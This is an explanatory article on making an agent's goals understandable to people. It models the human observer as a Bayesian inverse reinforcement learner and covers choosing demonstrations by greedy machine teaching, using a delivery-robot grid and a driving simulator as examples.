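# Explaining an agent's goals by modelling what a human infers from its behaviour

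## How an observer can infer an agent's goals from its behaviour

When people watch a robot or another automated system, they form beliefs about what it is trying to achieve and use them to predict what it will do next. Researchers who want to make such systems easier to understand can model this inference as a calculation. They assume that the agent (the robot or AI system) acts to do well under a reward function, a rule that scores what happens at each step. The observer infers this rule from the agent's behaviour, a process called inverse reinforcement learning (IRL). If people reason roughly this way, an explainer (either the agent itself or its designer) can choose behaviour that leads the observer to the right conclusion.

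*Reasoning about Counterfactuals to Improve Human Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Lee, Admoni and Simmons, 2022) uses the example of a delivery robot that carries packages across a grid. The robot loses 1 point for each action and 3 more for crossing a tile of mud. It goes around the mud when the detour adds two actions, because losing 2 points is better than losing 3, but drives straight through when the detour adds four.

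The observer sees the routes and none of the numbers. From the detour they can conclude that mud is bad, and roughly how bad: crossing the tile must cost the robot at least as much as two actions, or the detour would not have been worth it. (This takes for granted that actions cost something, which the observer can gather from the absence of pointless moves. If moving were free, the detour would show only that the robot gains nothing from mud.)

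The detour does not set an upper limit on the penalty for a mud tile, though. A robot that would cross the whole grid to avoid mud would have made the same detour, and an observer who has seen nothing else may well expect the robot to go round in the second place too. The robot's drive through the mud there shows that the penalty for one tile is at most four actions. The observer would have learned little from this second choice alone, since a robot with no aversion to mud would also have driven straight through. Together, the two choices put the penalty between two and four actions, and the true value is three.

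The observer learns only the ratio between the penalties. A robot that loses 10 points per action and 30 per mud tile will take the same routes as one that loses 1 point per action and 3 per mud tile.

### The decision process

The usual formal setting is the Markov decision process. A state is a full description of the situation at one moment, which for the robot means where it is and whether it has the package. An action is something the agent can do in a given state. *Machine Teaching for Human Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Lee, Admoni and Simmons, 2021) uses an earlier version of the delivery task, in which the actions are up, down, left, right, pick up, drop and exit. The transition function gives the probability of each next state, given the present state and the action. "Markov" means that these probabilities don't depend on anything earlier. On the robot's grid, each action has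 only one possible outcome. A discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. A reward t steps away is multiplied by γᵗ, so with γ = 0.9 a point ten steps ahead is worth about 0.35 now.

A trajectory ξ is the sequence of the agent's states and actions in one situation. A trajectory that an explainer shows so that the observer can learn from it is called a demonstration. A policy π gives an action, or a probability for each action, in every state, including states the agent never enters while anyone is watching. The observer sees trajectories and wants to know the policy.

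The agent's total score for a trajectory is its return:

G(ξ) = Σₜ γᵗ R(sₜ, aₜ, sₜ₊₁)

Most of the work on explaining goals assumes that the reward R is a weighted sum:

R(s, a, s′) = w·φ(s, a, s′) = w₁φ₁ + w₂φ₂ + … + wₖφₖ

Here φ lists the reward features, which are the things the reward function counts, and w lists the weight of each one. The return of a trajectory ξ is then also a weighted sum, G(ξ) = w·Φ(ξ), where Φ(ξ) lists each feature's discounted total over the trajectory.

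In the 2021 version of the delivery task, the features are "dropped off the package" (weight 26), "entered mud" (−3) and "took an action" (−1). Without discounting (γ = 1), a ten-action trip that goes round one mud tile earns 26 − 10 = 16. The direct trip takes eight actions but crosses the mud, so it earns 26 − 8 − 3 = 15, one point less than the detour. If the detour took twelve actions, it would earn only 26 − 12 = 14, and the direct trip would be better. Lee and colleagues also infer from the ten-action trip that a delivery must be worth at least ten actions to the robot, since it took ten actions to make one.

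The weighted sum is less restrictive than it looks, because a feature can be arbitrarily complicated. The more demanding assumption, made in both versions of the delivery task, is that the observer knows everything about the decision process except the weights. The 2022 version adds a battery recharging station with a positive weight. An observer who didn't know about the station would see the robot leave its route for no apparent reason, and might wrongly attribute the detour to mud.

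### From reward to behaviour and back

In the forward problem, the reward function is given and the task is to find a policy with the highest expected return. Reinforcement learning does this from experience, while planning calculates the policy from a known decision process. *A survey of inverse reinforcement learning* (Arora and Doshi, 2021) defines the inverse problem as finding the reward function that best explains a set of observed trajectories, or the policy itself, given the rest of the decision process.

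"Best explains" hides a good deal. Behaviour is evidence about a reward function only if one assumes something about how an agent with that reward function would act. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, call this assumption the behavioural model, and they count three as standard: optimality, Boltzmann rationality and maximum causal entropy. Optimality and Boltzmann rationality are both defined through the value of an action, Q(s, a), which is the expected return from taking action a in state s and acting as well as possible afterwards:

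Q(s, a) = E[ R(s, a, s′) + γ max_b Q(s′, b) ]

The simplest model is that the agent is optimal. It takes only actions with the highest value:

π(a | s) > 0 only if Q(s, a) = max_b Q(s, b)

The reasoning about mud above uses this model, which allows definite conclusions. If the penalty for a mud tile were only 1 point, an optimal robot would never make a two-action detour to avoid it, so a single such detour permanently rules out that penalty.

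Real agents make mistakes, and the second model, Boltzmann rationality, allows for them. Every action has some chance, and better actions have a greater one:

P(a | s) = exp(β Q(s, a)) / Σ_b exp(β Q(s, b))

The parameter β sets how reliable the agent is. At β = 0 it picks at random, and as β grows it approaches the optimal agent. If the robot can go round the mud or through it, going round is better by one point, and we ignore its other actions, it goes round 73% of the time at β = 1 and more than 99% of the time at β = 5. The earlier robot that loses only 1 point for mud would still make the two-action detour 27% of the time at β = 1, so an observer who sees the detour should consider that robot less likely without ruling it out. Ramachandran and Amir, whose 2007 paper is a common reference for the model, similarly used the agent's actions as evidence to update a probability distribution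 over reward functions.

There is something slightly odd about the Boltzmann agent. Its values Q assume perfect play from the next step on, and yet it errs at every step. The third model, maximum causal entropy, builds the randomness into the goal. The agent maximises

E[ Σₜ γᵗ ( R(sₜ, aₜ, sₜ₊₁) + α H(π(sₜ)) ) ]

where H is the entropy of the agent's choice in that state, a measure of how unpredictable the choice is, and α sets how much that counts. The resulting policy has the same exponential form as before,

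P(a | s) = exp(Qˢ(s, a)/α) / Σ_b exp(Qˢ(s, b)/α)

but with a "soft" value in which a smoothed maximum replaces the ordinary one:

Qˢ(s, a) = E[ R(s, a, s′) + γ α log Σ_b exp(Qˢ(s′, b)/α) ]

Under the smoothed maximum, a state with several decent options is worth more than a state with one good option and several terrible ones. Skalse and Abate give the example of a traveller who can take a direct train or a slightly faster route with changes. A perfect planner takes the faster route, but someone who knows they sometimes miss connections may well take the direct train. The entropy term roughly captures this caution.

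Economists reached the same model from different assumptions. In their version, called "dynamic discrete choice", the agent always takes the best option, but its payoffs include random shocks that only the agent sees. Kang (2026), in *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL*, proves that with shocks of a standard kind and scale, and α = 1, the two versions produce the same policy and the same distribution of observed trajectories. So an observer who relies on behaviour alone cannot tell an agent that randomises from one that is responding to something the observer cannot see.

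### Exchanging the roles

In 1998, Stuart Russell posed the inverse problem of inferring an agent's reward function from what it does, partly to model human and animal behaviour. *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, which he and Andrew Ng published in 2000, names two applications: learning a skill from an expert, and working out what reward a natural system is optimising. Arora and Doshi describe a well-known early success in which researchers recovered an expert pilot's preferences over 24 features from recorded flights, then used the resulting reward function to train a remote-controlled helicopter in advanced manoeuvres. In this work, the machine inferred the goals of a person or animal.

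In *Enabling Robots to Communicate their Objectives*, Huang, Held and colleagues (2017) made the person the observer and the robot the agent. A person watches a car act in a driving simulator and infers what it is optimising. Anca Dragan, who co-wrote that paper, discusses inference in both directions in *Robot Planning with Mathematical Models of Human State and Action* (2017). She writes that robots and people need to make inferences about each other, and that a robot's actions affect whether people infer correctly.

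Ordinary inverse reinforcement learning tries to find a reward function that nobody knows. Here the explainer typically knows the reward function already and has to find evidence that will lead someone else to it. Human imperfection also matters in a different place. When a machine learns from a person, the doubtful assumption is that the person acts optimally. A machine that a person is learning from may well be close to optimal (Huang and colleagues assume that their car is), but the person's inferences are less dependable. A machine learner can test the exact trajectory against every candidate reward function, whereas a person sees a car move over, more or less smoothly, and cannot reliably tell a perfect trajectory from a very slightly worse one.

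### What it means to understand a goal

For an observer, understanding the delivery robot could mean being able to predict its next action, having a feel for how long a detour it will take to avoid mud, or being able to state its reward function, in which a mud tile carries the same penalty as three actions.

Predicting an agent's actions and knowing its reward function are separate abilities, and an observer can have one without the other. Someone who has watched a dozen two-action detours can predict the thirteenth by remembering that the robot goes round mud. This is imitation learning, which predicts actions from similar past cases without inferring any reward. It fails at the first four-action detour. In a related result for machines, Abbeel and Ng (2004) proved in *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that their learner would perform nearly as well as the expert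 it copied, even though it might never recover the expert's reward function. Conversely, a person who can state the robot's reward weights may still be unable to work out what it will do in a complicated grid.

Huang and colleagues aim at the middle ability. They take understanding an objective to mean having a qualitative sense of the trade-offs, which a person can have without being able to write down an equation or score a single action correctly. But they measure prediction, by showing participants four trajectories in a new traffic situation and asking which one best matches the car's driving style. Lee and colleagues likewise ask people to predict the robot's behaviour in grids they have not seen.

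Part of the reason is that people usually need to predict what the agent will do. A passenger wants to know that the car will brake and merge behind the other vehicle, and an engineer certifying a delivery robot wants to know where it will drive. The alternatives are also awkward to test. Huang and colleagues point out that participants cannot be expected to write down a vector of weights, and that asking them to drive as the car would is not much better, because people find it hard to drive like anyone but themselves.

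Even if people could write down weights, their answers would be hard to score. Arora and Doshi describe this problem for machine learners, and it also applies to people. Two reward functions can differ in every number and still produce identical behaviour, as in the example of the robot with costs of 10 and 30, while two that agree almost everywhere can produce quite different behaviour. The distance between the observer's numbers and the true ones is therefore a poor measure of how well the observer can predict the agent's behaviour.

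Researchers can also ask people whether they feel they understand. Gyevnar and Towers (2025), in *Objective Metrics for Human-Subjects Evaluation in Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, object that such ratings measure users' opinions, not whether the explanation helped them do anything. They want researchers to score what people do after seeing an explanation. Prediction is one such measure, and *A Comparative User Evaluation of XRL Explanations using Goal Identification* (2025) uses another, which is whether people can identify the agent's goal.

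A good prediction score proves less when the test situations resemble the demonstrations, because an observer can then score well by imitation. A harder test for the delivery robot would be three mud tiles in a row, with a detour that takes eight extra actions. The robot treats each mud tile as equivalent to three extra actions, or nine in total, so it takes the detour. An observer who remembers only how the robot handled single tiles has no example to copy, and one who thinks each tile is equivalent to two and a half actions will wrongly predict that the robot crosses the mud.

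### Two sets of assumptions

The observer's behavioural model of the agent is one source of assumptions in this scheme. Suppose the robot's sensor misses a mud tile and the robot drives through it, although a two-action detour was available. An observer who assumes the robot is optimal will conclude that crossing mud is no worse than taking two actions. This conclusion is false, even though the observer made no error in reasoning.

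The explainer has an observer model, an assumption about how the observer updates beliefs about the reward function. The model must include guesses about the observer's behavioural model, their prior beliefs, the features they have in mind and how finely they compare routes. An explainer who assumes the observer counts tiles will suppose the two-action detour has shown them that mud is at least as bad as two extra actions, when the observer may have noticed only that the robot dislikes mud.

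The two are all the easier to confuse because the same formula can serve as either. Consider the rule that the probability of a trajectory, given weights w, rises exponentially with its return:

P(ξ | w) ∝ exp(λ w·Φ(ξ))

As a model of behaviour, this describes a noisy agent that takes better trajectories more often. Huang and colleagues use it as one of their observer models, in which the agent is perfectly optimal and the noise comes from the person, who has trouble comparing the total rewards of two trajectories. Both interpretations lead to the same beliefs, but checking the first would mean studying the agent, while checking the second would mean running experiments on people.

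## Modelling what the observer believes

An explainer has to predict what an observer will conclude from each trajectory they might see. The usual approach assumes the observer updates probabilities by Bayes' rule. *Exploring Computational User Models for Agent Policy Summarization* (Lage, Lifschitz et al., 2019) cites cognitive science research that models people's inferences about one another in the same way, so the idea has some support outside robotics.

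The observer starts with a prior P(w), which gives a probability to each possible list of reward weights. After watching trajectories ξ₁, …, ξₙ in n different situations, they believe

P(w | ξ₁, …, ξₙ) ∝ P(w) · P(ξ₁ | w) · … · P(ξₙ | w)

where ∝ means that the results still need rescaling so that they add up to 1. The term P(ξ | w), called the likelihood, is the probability the observer would give to the trajectory ξ if they were sure that the weights were w. Multiplying the likelihoods assumes that, for someone who already knew the weights, one trajectory would be no help in predicting the next.

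The prior matters most when the observer has seen little. In *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Ramachandran and Amir suggest fitting a machine learner's prior to the task. A uniform prior suits a learner that knows nothing, a prior concentrated near zero suits a world where most states carry no reward, and one with peaks at both extremes suits a task with a few valuable goals. For their 2022 experiment with people, Lee and colleagues assumed that participants started out expecting a penalty for each action, because people tend to expect efficiency, and had no other expectations about the weights.

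The models in the rest of this section differ mainly in the likelihood.

### Exact inference

Suppose the observer assumes that the agent is optimal and can check this assumption perfectly. The likelihood is then

P(ξ | w) = 1 if w·Φ(ξ) ≥ w·Φ(ξ′) for every trajectory ξ′ the agent could have taken, and 0 otherwise

Each demonstration rules out the reward weights under which some other trajectory would have scored higher. It does not distinguish between the weights that remain, so an observer with a uniform prior ends up with a uniform belief over them. The remaining weights form the behaviour equivalence class of the demonstrations, the set of reward functions under which the behaviour shown would be optimal.

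The class has a simple shape. Moving everything in the condition above to one side gives

w·(Φ(ξ) − Φ(ξ′)) ≥ 0

For each alternative ξ′, the weights that satisfy this inequality form a half-space, which is the region on one side of a flat boundary through the origin. The behaviour equivalence class is the overlap of all these half-spaces.

For the delivery robot, take two features, mud tiles crossed and actions taken, and ignore discounting. In the first demonstration, the direct route would have taken n actions and crossed one mud tile, and the robot instead took n + 2 actions and crossed none. The difference in features is

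(0, n + 2) − (1, n) = (−1, 2)

so −w_mud + 2w_action ≥ 0, or w_mud ≤ 2w_action. In the second demonstration, the robot drove through the mud in n actions although a dry route of n + 4 was available:

(1, n) − (0, n + 4) = (1, −4)

This gives w_mud ≥ 4w_action. The demonstrations contain no pointless moves, such as stepping forward and back again, which gives a third constraint, w_action ≤ 0. If w_action is strictly negative, dividing the first two inequalities by it reverses them. The penalty for crossing a mud tile is therefore at least 2 times the penalty for an action, from the first demonstration, and at most 4 times, from the second.

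Every boundary passes through the origin, so multiplying all the weights by the same positive number never moves them across a boundary, and the constraints restrict only the ratios between the weights. The origin also satisfies every constraint, because a robot whose weights are all zero has no reason to prefer any route. Lee and colleagues remove both problems by considering only weight vectors of length 1. With two features, these vectors form a circle. With the battery recharging station as a third feature, they form the surface of a sphere.

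The size of the part of the circle or sphere that remains after a demonstration measures the observer's uncertainty. On the two-feature circle, the absence of pointless moves leaves 180 of the 360 degrees. The first detour reduces this to about 27 degrees, and the drive through the mud reduces it to about 12.5. A prior spread evenly over the circle is not spread evenly over mud costs. After the first demonstration, costs above 4 actions occupy about 14 of the 27 degrees, so an observer with this prior would think it slightly more likely than not that the robot will make the four-action detour too.

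*Algorithmic and Human Teaching of Sequential Decision Tasks* (Cakmak and Lopes, 2012) measures uncertainty by drawing random weights from a box and counting the share that meet every constraint. *Machine Teaching for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Brown and Niekum, 2018) points out a flaw in this measure. Suppose the delivery robot can cross the mud or take a detour of exactly three extra actions, both routes are equally good, and the explainer shows the robot taking each. The two resulting constraints fix the mud cost at exactly 3. The remaining weights lie on a plane, which has no volume, so the measured uncertainty is zero even if the observer still has no idea how much the robot values recharging.

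A demonstration is usually consistent with more reward functions than the agent's full policy is. Brown and Niekum illustrate this with a grid of six cells, one of them grey, in which the agent avoids the grey cell when it starts in the top right corner. A demonstration from a less revealing starting point shows only that grey is no better than white, so the agent might be ignoring colour. A demonstration from the top right corner is consistent with the same reward functions as the whole policy, which means the two have the same behaviour equivalence class.

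Ng and Russell had already shown that, for a full policy, it is enough to compare the agent's choice at every state with each other action, assuming that the agent follows its usual policy afterwards. Many programs apply the same check to single demonstrations because it needs little computation. This shortcut can keep some weights that a comparison of whole routes would exclude, since a long detour may differ from the direct route in several choices.

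Exact inference is too demanding to describe how people infer goals. In the driving simulator of Huang and colleagues, the reward function has five weights, and the exact model identified them all from one example. Every other candidate reward function would have produced a trajectory at least slightly different from the one shown, and an exact observer notices every difference, which no passenger could do.

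### Observers who judge approximately

Huang and colleagues therefore replace the test of optimality with a distance. For each candidate w, the observer imagines the trajectory ξ_w that would have been best under w, and compares it with the trajectory they saw. Call the distance between them d. The observer can use it in two ways:

Deterministic: P(ξ | w) ∝ 1 if d ≤ τ, and 0 otherwise

Probabilistic: P(ξ | w) ∝ exp(−λd)

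A deterministic observer still eliminates candidates, but keeps any whose best trajectory is within τ of the one shown. A probabilistic observer eliminates none and instead considers distant candidates less likely. Tracking a probability for every candidate may be harder for a person than remembering which ones are still possible.

What counts as distance depends on what the observer finds difficult. If they have trouble adding up rewards, the natural measure is

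d = w·Φ(ξ_w) − w·Φ(ξ)

This is the regret of the trajectory shown, meaning the reward it loses compared with the best one, calculated with the candidate weights.

Another observer may be limited by what they can see. The Euclidean distance is the average gap between the agent's states at matching times on the two trajectories:

d = (1/T) Σₜ ‖sₜʷ − sₜ‖

where sₜʷ is the state at time t on ξ_w and T is the number of time steps. The two measures can disagree sharply. Two equally long routes on opposite sides of a building have the same reward and look nothing alike, whereas a route that clips the corner of a mud patch may look almost the same as one that just misses it.

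The third measure, strategy-based distance, describes an observer who notices only the type of manoeuvre. The distance is zero if both trajectories are of the same type, such as merging in front of another car, and infinite if they are of different types. This observer sees no difference between merging behind a car with a wide gap and merging so close behind it that the bumpers nearly touch.

Two effects and three distances make six combinations but only five different models, because one of the distances can only be zero or infinite. For that distance, exp(−λd) is either 1 or 0, so the probabilistic version eliminates the same candidates as the deterministic one. Exact inference is the deterministic model with reward-based distance and τ = 0. When Huang and colleagues tested the five models on people, Euclidean distance with a fixed threshold worked best.

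They reasoned that people can learn from examples but need several of them, and chose τ and λ by searching powers of ten from 10⁻⁵ to 10⁵ for values that made each model behave that way. The values are a reasonable guess about human learners, not estimates from people's judgements, so a poor result for one model could be due to its distance measure or to the value chosen for its parameter.

Reward-based distance also depends on the scale of the weights. Suppose an observer with λ = 1 sees the two-action detour and considers a robot that loses 1 point for mud and 1 per action. This robot loses 1 point more on the detour than on the direct route, so the detour's likelihood is about 0.37. For a robot that loses 10 points for each, the regret is 10 and the likelihood is about 0.00005, even though the two robots would always behave identically. λ is therefore meaningful only once the explainer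 has fixed the scale.

In *Closed-loop Teaching via Demonstrations to Improve Policy Transparency*, Lee, Simmons and Admoni (2024) soften the half-spaces themselves. Weights on the correct side of a boundary keep their probability, while the probability of weights on the wrong side falls exponentially with distance from the boundary. If there is only one alternative route, this is the same as the probabilistic reward-based model, except that the regret is divided by the length of the feature difference. They made the change because people contradict themselves. A participant may watch the two-action detour and then, in a test, predict that the robot will drive through mud to avoid a detour of one action. An exact model that takes both as evidence of the participant's beliefs needs a mud cost of at least 2 and at most 1, so it rules out every possible set of weights.

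### A worked example

Suppose the observer knows that the robot loses 1 point for each action, and starts out thinking that the penalty for a mud tile is equally likely to be 1, 3 or 5 points. The exact observer rules out 1 after the first demonstration, because a robot with that penalty would have driven straight through, and rules out 5 after the second, because a robot with that penalty would have gone round, which leaves only 3.

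With reward-based distance and λ = 1, the probabilistic observer's beliefs depend on the regret of each choice under each candidate. The detour in the first demonstration loses 2 points. If the penalty for mud is 1, the direct route would have lost only 1 point, so the regret is 1 and the likelihood is e⁻¹, or about 0.37. If the penalty is 3 or 5, the detour was the best route and the likelihood is 1. Dividing each likelihood by their total, 2.37, gives the beliefs after the first demonstration. In the second, the robot drives through the mud instead of taking a detour that would lose 4 extra points. The regret is 1 if the penalty is 5 and 0 otherwise.

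| Mud cost | Regret in first demonstration | Belief after first | Regret in second demonstration | Belief after both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.16 | 0 | 0.21 |
| 3 | 0 | 0.42 | 0 | 0.58 |
| 5 | 0 | 0.42 | 1 | 0.21 |

The observer now considers the correct mud cost the most likely, but gives it a probability only slightly above one half. The probability of a mud cost of 1 has risen from 0.16 to 0.21 since the first demonstration, because a robot with that cost would also drive through the mud, and because the probability lost by a cost of 5 shifts to the other costs.

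How much the observer learns depends heavily on λ. After both demonstrations, the belief in a cost of 3 is 0.99 at λ = 5 but 0.36 at λ = 0.1, hardly more than at the start. An explainer who overestimates the observer's precision will therefore stop showing examples too early. A deterministic observer with τ = 1 learns nothing, because every regret in the table is within the threshold.

The short list of candidates also makes the exact observer look better informed than they are. The two demonstrations rule out costs below 2 and above 4, and 3 is the only candidate in between. Huang and colleagues likewise compute beliefs over a fixed sample of candidate weights. Lee and colleagues (2021) object that this approach needs the true reward function to be in the sample, and that the computation grows in proportion to the sample's size.

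### Noise in the observer or in the agent

The probabilistic reward-based model is equivalent to the exponential rule for noisy agents. Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008), in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, used that rule to learn the preferences of 25 taxi drivers in Pittsburgh from more than 100,000 miles of recorded driving. Written out in full, it is

P(ξ | w) = exp(λ w·Φ(ξ)) / Z(w)

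where Z(w) is the sum of exp(λ w·Φ(ξ′)) over all possible routes and makes the probabilities add up to 1. (They have no separate λ, which is the same as setting it to 1.)

For the approximate observer, writing out the regret gives

exp(−λ[w·Φ(ξ_w) − w·Φ(ξ)]) = exp(λ w·Φ(ξ)) · exp(−λ w·Φ(ξ_w))

The last factor contains the best trajectory under w but not the trajectory shown, so for given weights it is the same for every ξ. It therefore cancels when we rescale the probabilities of all the trajectories to add up to 1, leaving the formula for the taxi drivers. Lage and colleagues also note that the two models lead to the same computations, although one places the noise in the agent and the other in the observer.

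The cancellation requires that rescaling, which the worked example left out. Huang and colleagues also leave it out, after finding that it made very little difference in their simulator, but it does make some difference in the delivery example. If the robot has only the two routes to choose from, the rescaled model gives beliefs of 0.14, 0.37 and 0.49 after the first demonstration, so a mud cost of 5 becomes the most probable. A noisy robot would fail to make the detour 27% of the time if its mud cost were 3, but only 5% of the time if it were 5, so the detour is stronger evidence for 5. Without the rescaling, the observer treats the detour as equally strong evidence for every reward function under which it is optimal. After both demonstrations, the rescaled beliefs are 0.24, 0.51 and 0.24, close to those in the table.

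The two interpretations also differ in how they treat repeated behaviour. Suppose the robot makes the same two-action detour ten times. Multiplying the likelihoods in the unscaled model reduces the belief in a mud cost of 1 to about 0.00002. This makes sense if the agent is noisy, because it is unlikely to make the same mistake ten times in a row. But if the observer cannot tell the two routes' totals apart, they still cannot at the tenth viewing, so multiplying the likelihoods exaggerates what they learn.

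### What the observer has to know

All of these models, exact or approximate, assume the observer knows which features matter, how the environment works and what the agent could have done. They also assume the observer can work out the best behaviour for any candidate reward function.

Suppose the robot takes two extra actions to visit its recharging station, with no mud in sight, and the observer doesn't know that the station is a feature of the reward. An exact observer has to conclude that actions cost nothing or, if they were already sure that actions cost something, rule out every reward function. For the probabilistic observer in the worked example, the visit has a regret of 2 under all three mud costs, so every candidate's weight falls by the same proportion and the observer's beliefs don't change. Those beliefs therefore don't show that none of the candidates explains the behaviour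 well.

In *Teaching Inverse Reinforcement Learners via Features and Demonstrations*, Haug, Tschiatschek and Singla (2018) studied the problem for machine learners. In their example, an agent moves along a row of five cells whose rewards rise from left to right, and the learner can tell only whether the agent is in the middle cell. The optimal agent goes to the right-hand end and stays near it, but to this learner it looks exactly the same as an agent that goes to the left-hand end, where the rewards are lowest. They also prove, under a technical condition, that if any part of the reward depends on something the learner cannot perceive, optimal behaviour looks suboptimal under every non-trivial reward function the learner can express. Demonstrations alone cannot fix this, so Haug and colleagues also let the teacher point out missing features.

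Experiments with people have mostly avoided the difficulty. Lee and colleagues told their participants what the reward features were, so their results apply to observers who already know these features.

The observer's knowledge of the environment is just as important. An observer who overlooks a wall across the direct route will think the agent took a detour to avoid mud. Lage and colleagues expected people to rely less on inferring rewards when an environment is hard to predict. They tested people on a simple grid and on a simulated HIV treatment, in which switching two drugs on or off changes six medical measurements, and found that people reason differently in different settings.

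The models also assume that the agent itself knows the environment. When the delivery robot drives through mud, the model observer can only revise their opinion of its preferences, but a person might decide that it hadn't noticed the mud. *Can You See How I Learn?* (2025) collected 816 responses from 34 people who watched simulated robots learn. The participants drew conclusions about the robots' goals, but also about what the robots knew, how they made decisions and how they learned. These robots were still learning, so their knowledge was a more obvious topic than a finished robot's would be. Still, a model in which only the reward is uncertain can represent only the conclusions about goals.

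Every constraint on the weights comes from comparing what the agent did with something else it could have done. If the observer believes that the robot would get stuck in mud, they learn nothing about its preferences from the detour, because they think it had no choice. An observer who doesn't notice the four-action detour in the second demonstration can't put an upper limit on the mud cost. Exact inference assumes that the observer considers every alternative, but Lee and colleagues argue that people think of only a few.

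The observer must also be able to plan, because they have to work out the best trajectory under each candidate reward function before they can compare it with what they saw. In the 2021 study by Lee and colleagues, participants in every condition averaged less than half marks on the hardest predictions, even when the demonstrations contained, in principle, all the information they needed. Many of these tests required adding up rewards exactly. It is impossible to tell from a wrong prediction whether the participant misjudged the weights or judged them well but planned badly.

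Some people seem to reason roughly as these models assume. *Teaching Robot Policies to Humans Using Erroneous Examples* (Narayan, 2025) sorted participants by learning style and found that those whose reasoning resembled inverse reinforcement learning predicted the robot's behaviour best. Reasoning this way may improve predictions, or people who are good at such puzzles may tend to choose this approach. Other participants reasoned differently, so a single observer model will not describe all participants.

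## Choosing the situations in which the agent is shown

On an empty highway, a self-driving car keeps to its lane and drives at the speed limit whether it is aggressive or cautious, so a passenger can't learn which it is by watching. The difference shows when the car has to change lanes and another vehicle is in the way. An aggressive car speeds up and cuts in front, while a cautious one brakes and merges behind.

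Huang and colleagues use this example to argue that an explainer should choose the situations in which people watch an agent, while the agent acts as it normally would. People learn little from most situations that arise by chance. Huang (2019), in *Optimizing for Robot Transparency*, reports that in two thirds of the traffic situations in the team's simulator, the car can reach its goal without interacting with the other vehicle. Passengers who learn only from what happens on the road might need hours or days to understand how their car drives. Huang proposes training passengers beforehand, possibly in a simulator, because staging informative situations on a real road is often impractical.

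The same problem arises with the delivery robot. A person who watches it on a grid without mud learns nothing about the mud penalty, and watching it take the two-action detour a hundred times would still not give them an upper limit on the penalty.

### The machine-teaching objective

In machine teaching, the teacher already has a model, knows how the learner learns, and looks for data that will lead the learner to that model. This reverses ordinary machine learning, in which the data are given and the task is to find a model that fits them.

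To explain an agent's goals, the teacher is the explainer, the target is the true list of reward weights w\*, and the learner is the observer, as described by an observer model M. The data are the agent's trajectories in a series of environments E₁, …, Eₙ. (An environment here is everything about a situation except the reward function, such as the lanes, the other cars and the starting position.) Huang and colleagues state the objective as

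choose E₁, …, Eₙ to maximise P_M(w\* | ξ₁, …, ξₙ)

where ξᵢ is the best trajectory under w\* in environment Eᵢ. P_M is the observer's belief after seeing the trajectories, calculated by Bayes' rule with one of the likelihoods from the previous section.

Brown and Niekum instead set a standard that the learner has to reach and look for the cheapest way to reach it:

minimise |D| subject to w\*·(μ\* − μ̂) ≤ ε

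Here |D| is the number of demonstrations, μ\* lists the expected feature totals of the agent's own policy, and μ̂ lists those of the best policy under the weights the learner infers from D. The left side of the constraint is therefore the return, under the true reward function, that the learner would lose by acting on the inferred weights.

The two objectives treat equivalent reward functions differently. If an observer infers weights ten times the true ones, the loss is zero by Brown and Niekum's standard, but Huang and colleagues' objective counts the inference as an error when both sets of weights are among the candidates.

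### Greedy selection

An explainer cannot simply try every combination. There are about 5 × 10³⁶ ways to choose ten situations from the 21,216 in the driving simulator. Huang and colleagues therefore choose them one at a time:

1. Start with the observer's prior.
2. For each environment, work out what the agent would do there, and calculate how strongly the observer would believe in w\* after seeing it.
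3. Choose the environment that gives the highest belief, and update the observer's beliefs as if they had seen it.
4. Repeat from step 2 until there are ten examples or no environment would raise the belief any further.

This takes at most about 212,000 belief calculations. Planning takes much more computation, because the explainer needs the best trajectory in every environment under every candidate reward function. With 1,000 candidates, that is about 21 million trajectories. Huang computed them in advance, and selecting a sequence then took less than a minute.

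Suppose an exact observer knows that the delivery robot loses 1 point per action and thinks the mud penalty is equally likely to be any whole number from 1 to 9. The true penalty is 3, and the explainer has four grids:

| Mud tiles on direct route | Extra actions for detour | What the robot does | Penalties ruled out |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | Goes round | 1 |
| 1 | 4 | Drives through | 5, 6, 7, 8, 9 |
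| 1 | 8 | Drives through | 9 |
| 3 | 8 | Goes round | 1, 2 |

The observer's belief in the true penalty starts at 1/9. The grid with the four-action detour would raise it to 1/4, more than any other, so the explainer picks it first, which leaves 1, 2, 3 and 4 as candidates. The grid with three mud tiles would now raise the belief to 1/2, and the one with the two-action detour only to 1/3, so the explainer picks the three-tile grid next. Neither remaining grid would raise the belief further, so the procedure stops with 3 and 4 still possible. To rule out 4, the explainer would need a new grid, such as one with three mud tiles and a ten-action detour.

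Picking the best example at each step does not always produce the best set. Suppose six wrong reward functions remain, and two environments would each eliminate a different three. A third environment would eliminate two from each group. The explainer would pick the third environment first because it eliminates four, but would then still need both of the others, and would use three examples where two were enough.

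There is a limit to how badly this can go for an observer who eliminates candidates permanently and starts with a uniform prior. Let f(A) be the number of candidates eliminated by a set of environments A. If there are N candidates, the observer's belief in w\* is 1/(N − f(A)), so the explainer maximises the belief by maximising f. Adding an environment never reduces f. It also helps less when the observer has already seen more. If every environment in A is also in B, then for any further environment E,

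f(A ∪ {E}) − f(A) ≥ f(B ∪ {E}) − f(B)

This holds because E contradicts the same candidates whenever the observer sees it, and the larger set may already have eliminated some of them. For example, the grid with the eight-action detour would rule out one penalty if the observer saw it first, but none if the observer had already seen the grid with the four-action detour. Mathematicians call a function with this property submodular.

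In 1978, Nemhauser, Wolsey and Fisher analysed greedy selection for such functions. Suppose the best set of n environments eliminates F candidates, and the greedy choices have eliminated g so far. Adding the best set would eliminate at least F − g more, so at least one environment in it must eliminate (F − g)/n or more on its own. The next greedy choice eliminates at least as many, so each step closes at least 1/n of the remaining gap to F. After n steps the gap is at most (1 − 1/n)ⁿ F, which is less than F/e. Greedy selection thus eliminates at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, as many candidates as the best set would.

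The guarantee applies to the number of candidates eliminated, so it can hold even when the observer's belief in w\* remains low. Suppose the best ten examples would eliminate all 999 wrong candidates, leaving the observer certain of the truth. Greedy selection is then guaranteed to eliminate only 632 of them, which would leave the observer's belief in w\* below 0.3%. Greedy selection can do far better than this worst case, as it did in the driving simulator, where one example was enough for the exact observer.

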